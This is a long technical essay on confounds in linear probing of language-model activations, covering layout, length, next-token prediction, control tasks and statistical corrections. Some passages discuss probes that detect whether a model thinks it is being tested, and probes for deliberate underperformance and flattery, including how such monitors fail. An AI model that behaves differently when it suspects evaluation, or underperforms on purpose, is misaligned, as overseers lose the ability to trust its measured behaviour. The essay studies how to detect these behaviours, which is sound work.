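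The researcher can also stratify the probe's AUROC by length, as with difficulty. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) used this approach for a style of prompt that token count alone could identify with an AUROC of 0.87. These prompts got worse answers, and the difference persisted in all five length ranges, including prompts of 3 to 14 tokens. A harsher test of the refund probe reverses the usual pattern by scoring it on short refund requests and long questions about shoe sizes.

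## Output format and the position where activations are read

Two groups of prompts can match in length and vocabulary but differ in layout. Suppose the shop's refund requests arrive through a web form, with separate lines for the order number, the item and the reason, while other questions arrive as plain chat. A probe could tell them apart by layout alone. The format of the reply causes a similar problem. If refund requests call for an answer in JSON, the activation at the end of the prompt may already encode the upcoming opening brace, and a probe may detect that brace instead of whether the JSON rule applies. The risk of either problem depends on which token the researcher takes the activation from.

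### Layout survives to the end of the prompt

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) presented the same examples to Llama-2-7B in ten different layouts. A classifier then identified the layout from the last layer's activation just before the model wrote its first token. It used a 100-number summary of the activation's 4,096 values and was still at least 98% accurate on all 31 tasks, where guessing would give 10%. This classifier was more flexible than a linear probe, but the result shows that a lot of information about layout is available at the position most applicability probes use.

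Layout becomes a confound when each class comes from a different source, because sources format their text differently. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) reached 100% probe accuracy at the last input token, using labels that corresponded exactly to the questions' source data sets.

Matching prompts by length does not control for differences in their layout. Devbunova matched prompts this way for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, using 1,076 questions from three public benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) and 1,076 messages from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. Training data for such probes usually contrasts benchmark questions with chat messages.

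Two more groups of prompts broke the link between layout and label. For the first, another language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, producing real requests that look like a test. The second uses opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark built from dialogues, as test items that look like chat.

Devbunova trained one linear probe on the usual two groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. The table gives the share of each group that the probes labelled "evaluation" at layer 24. The last column, added here, shows the result for a hypothetical probe that detected only whether a prompt originally came from ShareGPT.

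| Prompts | Correct label | Trained on two groups | Trained on four groups | Recognises only ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| MuTual opening lines | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| ShareGPT requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark items | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% | 0% |

The probe with the usual training mislabelled nearly all the rewritten requests as "evaluation" and missed every MuTual line, so it was responding to the layout. The share of rewritten requests it mislabelled barely changed between layer 8 and layer 31. Tone had almost no effect. When the rewriting model made the requests formal and academic but kept their layout, the probe labelled about 0% of them "evaluation".

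An early version of the experiment would have understated the problem because the rewriting model had filled in parts of an answer in some multiple-choice prompts. The probe labelled only 55 to 70% of those prompts "evaluation". After Devbunova removed the stray answers, the share rose to 94 to 95%. When a language model is used to rewrite prompts, reading a sample of the results can catch such errors.

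### Source as the remaining rival

Training on all four groups cut the error on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2%. Devbunova concludes that a probe can learn a prompt's context once layout no longer predicts the context. But every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did. Rewriting a request changes its layout but not its subject, and requests to chatbots differ in subject from exam questions. A probe that recognised ShareGPT material would do about as well as the one trained on all four groups, as the last column shows.

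The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. The first line of an everyday dialogue contains no sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe probably detected only the typical look of a MuTual line.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and both labelled every request "deployment". Devbunova takes this as a warning against using such probes as general safety monitors. The result also bears on the question of source, because the second probe gave these requests and the MuTual lines opposite labels even though both come from benchmarks. Many of the requests are commands like those users give chatbots, so they may simply be closer to ShareGPT than to MuTual.

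Each item has to appear under both labels to rule out source as an explanation. A researcher could take benchmark questions and ShareGPT requests, write each in both layouts, and add a sentence stating either that this is a test or that a user needs the answer. Source, layout and stated context then vary independently across eight combinations, so neither source nor layout predicts the label. Noël's prompts meet this condition for source, because the task text was identical under every description. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) similarly built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and differ only in whether the wording suggests a test or real use.

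Unmatched test data can confound a probe's scores even if the probe was trained on matched pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied its probe to four data sets, including real conversations from WildChat and mathematics problems from GSM8K. A difference in probe score between those two could come from layout or subject.

A probe can also use the wording of the sentence that announces the test as a shortcut, since that sentence is now the only difference between the classes. The researcher should therefore write several versions of it and keep some for the test set. Testing on sources not used in training is also useful, because a probe that has learned the stated context should still work on them.

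The shop's researcher can do the same by putting every message into both layouts, web form and chat. If only old logs are available, the researcher can score the probe separately within each channel. It is fair to compare web-form refund requests with web-form complaints, but not with chat questions about shoe sizes.

### The next word as a linear direction

The format of the reply can mislead a probe for a reason that follows from how a model chooses its next token. The model has one output vector uₜ for each token t in its vocabulary. It compares these vectors with the last layer's activation h, after a final rescaling, and computes

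P(t) = exp(uₜ · h) / Σₛ exp(uₛ · h)

Suppose that the shop's model opens JSON replies with a brace and prose replies with "Sure". Considering only these two tokens, the probability of the brace is

P(brace) / (P(brace) + P(Sure)) = σ((u_brace − u_Sure) · h)

This is the formula for a linear probe, with w = u_brace − u_Sure and b = 0. The last layer therefore always contains a direction that predicts which of the two words the model is about to write, because the model uses that direction to choose between them. If the model answers in JSON whenever the refund rule applies, the same direction also predicts whether the rule applies. Good behaviour then guarantees a good probe score at the last layer, so the score provides no evidence beyond the behaviour itself.

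The coming word is less dominant in earlier layers, but it can already be present. Stolfo and colleagues compared each instruction direction with the model's output vectors and found that the JSON direction already favoured a brace at layer 18 of Phi-3. The bullet-list direction favoured bullets and asterisks, and the German direction favoured common German words such as "die" and "im". Other directions seem to carry the subject of the instruction instead. The direction for lowercase text favoured "lower" and "lowest", and the one for Urdu favoured "Islam" and "Pakistan", which are unlikely first words for a reply in Urdu script. So an instruction direction can mix the coming output with the topic of the instruction, and the mixture differs between instructions.

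Reversing the required format in half of the prompts, as in the eight-cell design, keeps the condition from predicting the next token. Where that is impractical, the researcher can require every reply to open with the same phrase, such as "Reply:", whether JSON or prose follows. The next token is then the same under both labels, although the activation may still encode a brace that appears later in the reply.

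Another check is to train a comparison classifier to predict the label from the model's next-token probabilities at the position where the probe reads its activation. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the probe found anything beyond the next token. The check is most informative for instructions that affect the reply late. For example, a three-sentence limit hardly constrains the first word, so a classifier given the probabilities for that word should do poorly.

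### Information about later parts of the reply

Activations at the end of the prompt contain some information about what a model will write much later. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write responses, then predicted properties of those responses from activations at the end of the prompt. They chose properties that the first token does not determine, such as the length of the response, which animal appears in a story, and which answer the model gives after explaining its reasoning. Their probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, beat random guessing on all the classification tasks, and the predicted lengths correlated with the true lengths. The probes kept part of their accuracy on prompts from a different data set.

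Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a definition, and a text classifier could learn that from the wording alone. The results show that it is reasonable to look for information about the coming reply at the end of the prompt, but not that the model has formed a plan beyond what the wording of the request implies.

### Accuracy before and during the reply

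Rocchetti and Ferrara reached the opposite conclusion for instructions. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B on nine tasks, ranging from word counts and JSON to sentiment and formality. Their probes predicted whether a reply satisfied the prompt, using activations from three regions: the template tokens between the prompt and the reply, the body of the reply, and the token that ends it. Accuracy stayed near 0.5 before the reply, rose to between 0.85 and 0.95 during it, and peaked at the end. Rocchetti and Ferrara infer that models monitor constraints while writing and plan little in advance.

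Heo and colleagues had found AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on unseen tasks at the same position, the end of the prompt. The two studies' results also differ for the middle of the reply, where Heo and colleagues' probes scored 0.54 to 0.58, compared with 0.72 to 0.86 at the end of the reply.

The appendix to Rocchetti and Ferrara's paper explains why probes performed near chance on activations read before the reply. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of texts in advance, some from four language models and some from existing corpora. They then placed each text after a prompt and ran the probed model over both, so the model did not write its own replies. For incorrect examples, they paired a prompt with a correct response to a different version of the same task. For example, a good 20-word sentence became an incorrect response to a request for five words.

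The activation h at the end of the prompt is the same whatever text follows it. If half of the texts placed after a request for five words comply, then

P(complies | h) = P(complies | prompt) = 0.5

No probe that reads activations before the reply can do better than guessing on such data, even if the model plans every word of its replies. An accuracy of 0.5 at that position follows from how the data were constructed, so it isn't evidence for or against planning. Two of the models that supplied texts had the same names and sizes as probed models, but swapping the texts still removed the connection between a prompt and what the model would have written for it.

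Heo and colleagues used replies that the models wrote themselves, which is the right kind of data for a claim about planning. But instruction type alone predicts compliance better than their probe does. So neither study settles whether a model represents in advance that it will comply. Settling this would require comparing the model's own replies within one instruction type and at similar difficulty.

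Heo and colleagues' probes performed worse in the middle of a reply, which they suggest is because activations there mostly encode information about the next token. A probe that detects only instruction type could also show this dip, because the type is probably easiest to read right after the instruction.

Dong and colleagues saw a similar dip for story characters and for whether an answer would be correct. They applied already-trained probes to later positions in the response, so the information may have been there in a form those probes could not detect. Comparing positions fairly requires training a new probe at each one, with the same number of examples.

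### What the nine tasks do show

Swapping texts between prompts is a sound way to test whether a model that reads an instruction and a text represents that they match, although it can't support a conclusion about planning. The 20-word sentence counts as correct after one prompt and incorrect after another, so neither the prompt nor the text alone should reveal the label. Pairing every message with two rules protects an applicability probe in the same way.

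The protection is uneven, however. A swapped sentence breaks a ban on the word "house" only if it happens to contain "house", so sentences that contain many of the banned words will be incorrect more often than others. For some instructions, including term exclusion and character counts, accuracy passed 0.9 within the first layers. That is surprisingly early for a model to have compared the requested number of characters with the actual number, so the probe may be relying on a cue in the text. A classifier given only the response would show how strong that cue is.

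A probe trained on one task usually did poorly on the others, with exceptions such as Llama's probe for topic, which was 78 to 87% accurate on sentiment and on excluded words. A general probe trained on all nine tasks had an average accuracy 0.04 to 0.08 lower than that of the nine specialised probes, depending on the model. Those averages include positions before the reply, where no probe could succeed, so the gap within the reply is probably larger. The weak transfer between tasks agrees with Heo and colleagues' failure to predict compliance on unseen instruction types. These probes did not detect a shared signal for "this text satisfies the instruction", though one may exist.

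Rocchetti and Ferrara also compared their constrained tasks with open-ended text, such as a continuation of "What a beautiful". They measured the size of the part of each activation that the probes could use. If the probes depended on something specific to constraints, that part should be small when there is no constraint. In Llama, it was small for most tasks, but in Qwen it was often larger than in the constrained tasks. The constrained prompts used the models' chat template (the fixed markers around each turn of a conversation) and the open-ended ones did not, so any difference between the two sets could come from the template as easily as from the constraint. A cleaner baseline would keep the template and ask for "a sentence" instead of "a sentence with five words".

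Another experiment removed from the activations everything that one task's linear probe could use, and measured how far this lowered the accuracy of another task's probe:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

If removing the sentiment directions lowers a topic probe's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70, the normalized drop is 0.5, meaning the probe has lost half of its advantage over guessing. Rocchetti and Ferrara call these dependencies causal, but they fed the altered activations only to other probes and never ran the rest of the model on them. The experiment therefore shows which probes share information, but not whether the model's replies depend on that information.

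### Instructions at input and output tokens

Probes that predict a task's answer can also show where an instruction has its effect. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families a short text and a yes/no question about it, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or a scenario plausible. They used five such tasks with 5,000 items each. Linear probes predicted the correct answer from activations averaged over the text's tokens and, separately, from activations at the output.

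Each prompt came in three versions: one with the instruction before the text, one with the instruction after it, and one with four solved examples instead of an instruction. Changing the version moved the probes' accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points at the text's tokens and 2.2 points at the output. When the instruction comes after the text, the text's activations cannot contain any information about it. They still predicted the answer almost as well as when the instruction came first, so reading the instruction in advance added little.

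An irrelevant instruction to count how many times the letter "a" occurred also lowered the score of the probe for the original question more at the output (10 points) than at the text (2 points).

Across models, tasks and versions, the output probe's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the model's own accuracy, compared with −0.15 for the text probe. Part of the 0.62 correlation may be automatic, because a probe that detects whether the model answers "yes" or "no" is right exactly as often as the model is. Consistent with this explanation, the output probe agreed with the model's answers most in the earliest layers, where an activation mainly reflects the token at its own position.

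Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction, which amounts to leaving its tokens out of the sum in the formula for attention heads. They did it in two ways:

| Tokens that could no longer attend to the instruction | Model's accuracy | Probe at the text | Probe at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text only | −4.0 points | −0.8 | small change |
| Everything after the instruction | −58.0 points | −0.8 | −3.0 |

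The model needs the instruction when it answers but barely needs it while reading the text. The 58-point drop exaggerates how much of the task the model loses, though. Accuracy with the instruction first fell from about 66% to about 8%, whereas random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time. Most of the replies must therefore have been something other than "yes" or "no", which is unsurprising because the blocked instruction also specified that answer format. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the loss of the format from the loss of the task, and they treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

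These results concern the answer to a question, not adherence. Every instruction applied to every text, so the probes could not learn to detect whether an instruction applied, and they were not trained to predict whether the model obeyed. For the refund rule, the results suggest that activations at a customer's message will carry much the same information whatever the system prompt contains, and that signs of the rule are more likely to appear after the message ends. Averaging over all of a text's tokens could also hide a strong effect at a single token. In the robot study by Ji and colleagues, the instruction was readable at the image patches of the object it named, so input positions can carry the instruction in some models.

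### Choosing the position

The claim determines which tokens are eligible, and each position has its own rival explanation.

| Claim | Where to take the activation | Main rival there |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's condition holds | End of the prompt, after both rule and message | First word of the reply |
| The coming reply will comply | End of the prompt, with the model's own replies as labels | Instruction type and difficulty |
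| The reply is about to break the rule | In the reply, before the violation | Text written so far |
| A finished reply complies | End of the reply | Anything visible in the reply |

To detect whether a rule applies, a probe must read activations at a token that comes after both the rule and the part of the message that determines whether it applies. Researchers can therefore test a probe by checking when its score rises. For example, the messages "I bought a jacket last week and I want my money back" and "I bought a jacket last week and I want another one" produce identical activations up to and including "want", so no probe can separate them before the next word. The score should rise only after "want". In ordinary messages, which don't share their openings, a probe that succeeds before the customer has asked for anything must be using some other cue, such as the subject or the channel.

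Another check is to move the rule to the end of the prompt, so that the message's tokens can't carry any information about it. If a probe at those tokens still predicts whether the rule applies, the message alone is enough to predict it, and the researcher needs to pair the messages with a second rule.

A probe meant to predict compliance before the model responds must read activations at the end of the prompt. A probe meant to warn of a violation in progress can use later tokens, but developers should choose them with the rule in mind. If the rule is a three-sentence limit, the model breaks it by writing another word after the third sentence, so a probe at the end of that sentence needs to detect only the next token. Success at the end of the first sentence would be more interesting.

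A probe that reads activations from the reply should also be compared with a text classifier that is given the prompt and the reply up to that point. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias, and found that removing text that revealed the behaviour lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

The position where a probe works best may not be the one the model uses. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the final rhyme from the line break after the first line. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. They kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first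 line, although probes could also read it at the line break.

"The last token" is ambiguous because chat templates add markers after the user's message. It can mean the last token of that message or the marker that opens the model's turn. Noël wrote twelve versions of one published probing method, all consistent with its description, that differed in choices such as which tokens and layers to include, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single factor and far more than the differences between models. A study should therefore state the exact token, the layer and the full template, and fix all three before looking at the test set.

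## Control tasks and statistical adjustment

A powerful enough probe can memorise which inputs go with which label, and its score then depends more on the probe than on the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes testing for this by training the same probe a second time, on meaningless labels, and measuring how well it does.

### Random labels for words

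Hewitt and Liang worked on part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation at each word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it fixed. If "jacket" drew "adverb", it counted as an adverb wherever it occurred. A probe can get these tags right only by learning them word by word. The measure is

selectivity = score on the real labels − score on the control task

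Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and got these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real tags.

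Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which could explain its slightly higher accuracy. A researcher comparing layers for the refund rule should expect the same problem, since the rule's own words are easy to read from early layers.

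A control task only works if the units given random labels appear in both the training and the test data. Words do, so a probe can raise its test score by memorising their tags, but customer messages mostly don't recur. If the researcher gives each of 1,000 different messages its own random label, no probe can beat 0.5 on the held-out ones, and selectivity is just the real score minus 0.5. A linear probe with 4,096 weights could fit random labels on 800 training messages perfectly, and this control would never reveal it. The researcher has to assign the random labels to something that appears in both sets, such as the instruction type or the phrasing of the rule.

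### What a control task leaves in place

A control task does not rule out a confound that is correlated with the label. In the earlier example, "refund" occurs in 90% of the prompts where the rule applies and 10% of the others, so a probe that detects only this word is 90% accurate. Suppose the prompts use 20 phrasings of the rule, the researcher gives each phrasing a random label, and the probe fails to learn these labels and scores 50%. Its selectivity is then 40 points, even though it detects only the word. Random labels remove the correlation between the word and the label along with every other correlation, as shuffled labels did in the study of user preferences by Jang and colleagues.

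Sahoo and colleagues also shuffled labels to test the significance of their probe for types of reasoning. They found p < 0.0002, although each type came from its own data set.

A high control score is also ambiguous. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe got 74% of random tags right, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe itself can learn random tags. Each tag depends on the word, and the activations carry the word's identity.

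Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to penalising memorisation. They note that a look-up table with no trained weights would be the ideal solution to the control task. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because a probe's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in the activations, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

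The control score measures how well the probe and the activations together can identify the units that received random labels, which is useful to know if those units are the suspected confound. The dispute over whether to credit the probe or the activations therefore matters less for instruction adherence than it seems to.

### Two controls for instruction types

The obvious units in a compliance study are instruction types, and there are two useful ways to replace the labels.

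One control task gives each instruction type a single random label, so that all keyword prompts count as 1, say, and all end-phrase prompts as 0. This shows how well the probe can identify the type. With five types, there are 32 ways to assign the labels. Two of them give every type the same label, and the other 30 form 15 pairs that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, so the researcher can run one assignment from each pair and average the results.

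The control score will probably be close to 1, since instruction types differ so much in wording. Subtracting it from the real score makes little sense, because type fully determines the control labels, whereas real compliance varies within a type. A probe with a real AUROC of 0.80 would therefore have a selectivity of about −0.2 even if it detected compliance itself. The control shows only whether type is available to the probe. A control score near 0.5 would largely rule out type as a confound.

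The other control shuffles the real labels within each type. In the earlier example with 100 prompts of each type, the model complied with 90 keyword prompts and 30 end-phrase prompts. The shuffle keeps these counts but randomizes which prompts are labeled as complied with. Only a prompt's type still helps predict its label, so a control probe can reach at most the type-only AUROC of 0.81. The real score minus the control score estimates what the probe detects beyond type.

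This difference, the selectivity, could not exceed 0.19, because a perfect probe would score 1. The probe described earlier, with a within-type AUROC of 0.70, would have a selectivity of only 0.07, which looks small but is not negligible relative to that maximum. Researchers should report the maximum next to the result.

The researcher has to shuffle the labels separately in each fold, so that the compliance rates stay the same in the training and test data. The groups also need to be reasonably large. If a group holds only two prompts, with different labels, half of all shuffles leave the real labels in place, which raises the control score and makes selectivity look too small. The researcher can shuffle within finer groups, such as prompts of the same type and similar length, as long as they stay large enough. The control probe then keeps both confounds.

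### Controls by position in a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, applied both kinds of control to position rather than instruction type. They gave a model each question twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for just the answer. They saved the activation at every token of the reasoning and copied each one into the end of the answer-only prompt. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label, keeping all activations from one question in the same fold.

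Position was a confound because activations from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore detect an activation's approximate position and predict the usual success rate there. One control gave each position a fixed random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. The table shows average AUROCs over the 25 tasks.

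| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against random labels | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against shuffled labels | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The probes could decode position to some extent, but predicting success from the success rate at each position scored only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so position explains little of the real score. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for every task in both models, though it was only 0.04 for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about causes, where the probe scored near chance.

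Only the shuffled control works when the probe is tested on a new task. Mehrafarin and Konstas left out the control that assigns a random label to each position, because a position's label in one task is unrelated to its label in another. On unseen tasks, the real probes averaged 0.663 and 0.630, and the shuffled controls averaged 0.518 and 0.507.

These controls rule out only position as a confound. Activations at the same position come from different questions, so shuffling their labels also breaks the link between each question and its labels. If easy questions have more recovering activations, a probe that recognises easy questions would do well on the real labels and badly on the shuffled ones, giving it high selectivity. Scoring the probe within each question would test for this, and is possible for the roughly 96% of questions that had activations of both kinds.

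Here too, the next word is an alternative explanation. The activations came from late layers, and an activation taken just before the model writes its answer could carry that answer directly into the other prompt. The probe may partly be detecting that an answer is about to appear.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed a hundred examples and the other ten thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending a label from K equally likely classes takes log₂ K bits without a probe and −log₂ p bits with one, where p is the probability the probe gave the correct label.

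The receiver also needs the probe. In the "online" code, sender and receiver avoid transmitting it by each training the same probe on the labels sent so far:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁, given their activations)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ prompts. With 1,000 prompts for the refund rule, the sum might look like this:

| Prompts | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
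| 1 to 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101 to 200 | 0.8 | 80 |
| 201 to 400 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 401 to 1,000 | 0.4 | 240 |
| All | 0.54 | 540 |

A probe that learns quickly needs few bits to encode the labels in later blocks. Near-copies of a message should stay in the same block, because otherwise the labels of the later copies take almost no bits to encode.

A "variational" code charges for the probe's weights directly:

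L = KL(β‖α) − E Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

The sender and receiver agree in advance on α, a probability distribution over the weights. Training produces a new distribution β, and KL(β‖α) is the number of bits needed to move from α to β. E is the average over weights drawn from β. The online code is easier to use because it needs only ordinary training runs.

Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But with the online code, the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. When they varied the probe's size and depth on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of ten settings, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length is therefore the better tool for detecting memorisation,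 and it doesn't require searching for a suitably small probe.

One study compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word embeddings had random weights. Probes for parts of speech on the first contextual layer were 97.8% accurate for the trained model and 95.7% for the random one, but encoding the labels using the representations took 192,000 bits for the first and 294,000 for the second. The random layers mix the words of the input without having learned anything about language. Probing them for an instruction like a refund rule would show how accurate a probe can be when the layers only mix words.

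Description length does not protect against confounds and can even favour them, because layout and length are among the easiest properties to read from activations. If every refund request came through the web form, a probe would learn to recognise the form within a few dozen prompts, and the labels might take 150 bits to encode instead of 540. A more relevant measure is the number of bits the activations save when the confound is already known.

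### Adding the confound to the probe

Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues described earlier, measures this kind of saving. With Z as the confound and H as the activations,

gain = Perf([Z, H]) − Perf([Z, 0])

The zeros take the place of the activations, so that both probes have inputs of the same size. If performance is the negative of the average loss in bits, the gain estimates

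U(Y | Z) − U(Y | Z, H)

where U is the lowest average of −log₂ p(y) that any probe of the chosen kind can reach with those inputs. In the refund example, knowing whether the word occurs leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the label. If the word and the activations together leave 0.10 bits, the gain is 0.37 bits, and the word can't account for it. Hewitt and colleagues note that the method also works with description length, which would give L(Y | Z) − L(Y | Z, H).

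Pimentel and colleagues define a similar gain but estimate its two parts separately, using one probe on the activations and another on the word alone. In theory this gives the same answer, because the activations determine the word. But for Turkish parts of speech, they estimated that a language model's activations carried 0.13 bits less information than simple word vectors, even though the true gain cannot be negative. Conditional probing makes such results less likely because the larger probe receives all of the smaller one's inputs, but overfitting can still produce them.

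The choice between separate and conditional probing also affects comparisons between layers. With separate probes, ELMo's two contextual layers added 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the word embeddings. With conditional probing they added 0.22 and 0.20 bits, which halved the apparent gap between the layers.

*Confounds in neuroimaging*, which discusses the same problem for brain scans, advises against adding confounds to a classifier as features, because they contain exactly the information the researcher does not want the classifier to use. That would be a fair objection to reporting the combined probe's score, but conditional probing reports only the improvement over a probe trained on the confounds alone.

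The confound has to be in a form that the smaller probe can use. Suppose Z contains the topic of the rule and the topic of the message as separate inputs. A linear probe cannot compute from these whether the two match, so any simple word-match signal in the activations will count as a gain. The researcher should include word overlap in Z, along with combinations such as instruction type with phrasing.

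### Reweighting and regressing out

Brain-imaging researchers faced these questions earlier because they often can't change how a confound is distributed among their subjects. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) describes uncertainty about the source of the decoded information as a fundamental limitation of decoding studies. Two of the remedies are matching and stratifying, which are described above for difficulty and length.

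Unlike matching, reweighting keeps every prompt but lets some count for more. Each prompt gets the weight

w = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

where P(y, z) is the share of prompts with that label and that value of the confound. Of 1,000 prompts in the refund example, 450 fall under the rule and contain "refund", 450 do neither, and the two mismatched groups have 50 each. The common groups get a weight of 0.56 and the rare ones a weight of 5, so each group counts as 250 prompts. If the researcher uses these weights in both training and scoring, a probe that detects only the word gets 50%.

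The result then depends heavily on 100 unusual prompts. A standard measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². When the two labels are equally common, the word occurs in half of the prompts, and word and label agree in a share q of them, it comes to

effective size = 4q(1 − q) N

| Word and label agree in | Effective size of 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 75% | 750 |
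| 90% | 360 |
| 99% | 40 |
| 100% | 0 |

Regressing out changes the activations instead of the weights. The researcher predicts each number in the activation from the confound by linear regression and keeps only the remainder:

r = h − (a + Γz)

The regression should use only the training folds, and the resulting a and Γ should then be applied to the held-out fold, as *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control* does with brain scans. Otherwise the test data influence the correction, which can even push a probe below chance. When the confound and the label nearly coincide, a regression on all the data makes the average remainders of the two classes almost equal over the whole data set. If one class's average is slightly higher than the other's in the training folds, it then has to be lower in the held-out fold.

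Regression also removes too much, because it attributes to the confound everything that the confound and the label share. Suppose that one number in the activation depends only on whether the refund rule applies, and is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. This number averages 0.9 in prompts with "refund" and 0.1 in prompts without it, so the regression removes a difference of 0.8. The remainder averages 0.18 when the rule applies and −0.18 when it doesn't, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.36. In general, it shrinks to 4q(1 − q), the same factor as before.

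Scoring the probe separately on prompts with and without the word avoids this loss, because the correction shifts every activation within a group by the same amount. For the same reason, subtracting each instruction type's average activation, as suggested earlier, does no harm when the researcher scores the probe within each type.

Linear regression can also remove too little of a confound. If the activations encode length nonlinearly, a linear correction leaves some length information in the residuals. Researchers can check for this by training a more flexible classifier to predict the confound from the residuals.

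### When source and label coincide

Sahoo and colleagues applied this correction when testing whether Qwen3-14B has separate internal states for three types of reasoning. They took 250 questions for each type from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (finding the best explanation). Their probe reached 100% accuracy. When they regressed out the source of each question, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. They concluded that the separation came entirely from format. However, the correction could have had no other outcome on this data set, because each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark and regressing out the source therefore also removed the differences between types.

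The 100% accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning states. The fall to chance is not evidence against those states either, because accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the model encoded.

All the deductive questions came from LogiQA, and LogiQA supplied no other questions, so "source" and "type of reasoning" are the same variable. The best linear prediction of an activation from its source is the average activation for that source. Subtracting it leaves a remainder that averages zero for each type of reasoning. Adding option count and reply length to the regression doesn't change this, because least-squares remainders average zero within each source whenever the regression includes source.

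A linear probe trained on these remainders has nothing to learn. Start with all its weights at zero, so that it gives each class a probability of 1/3. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class k is

−(1/N) Σᵢ (1[yᵢ = k] − 1/3) rᵢ

where 1[yᵢ = k] is 1 for questions in class k and 0 for the rest. The sum of r over class k is zero, and so is the sum over all questions, so the slope is zero. The loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest level and no other dips, so a zero slope means that training can't improve on these weights. The probe treats every question alike and gets a third of them right.

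Suppose Qwen3-14B had one number in its activations that was exactly 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise. The regression would predict that number perfectly from the source and leave residuals of zero everywhere. A model with three separate reasoning systems and a model with only one would produce the same result. The small departure from 33.3% is unsurprising because Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which removes slightly less than the full averages, and because class averages vary a little between folds.

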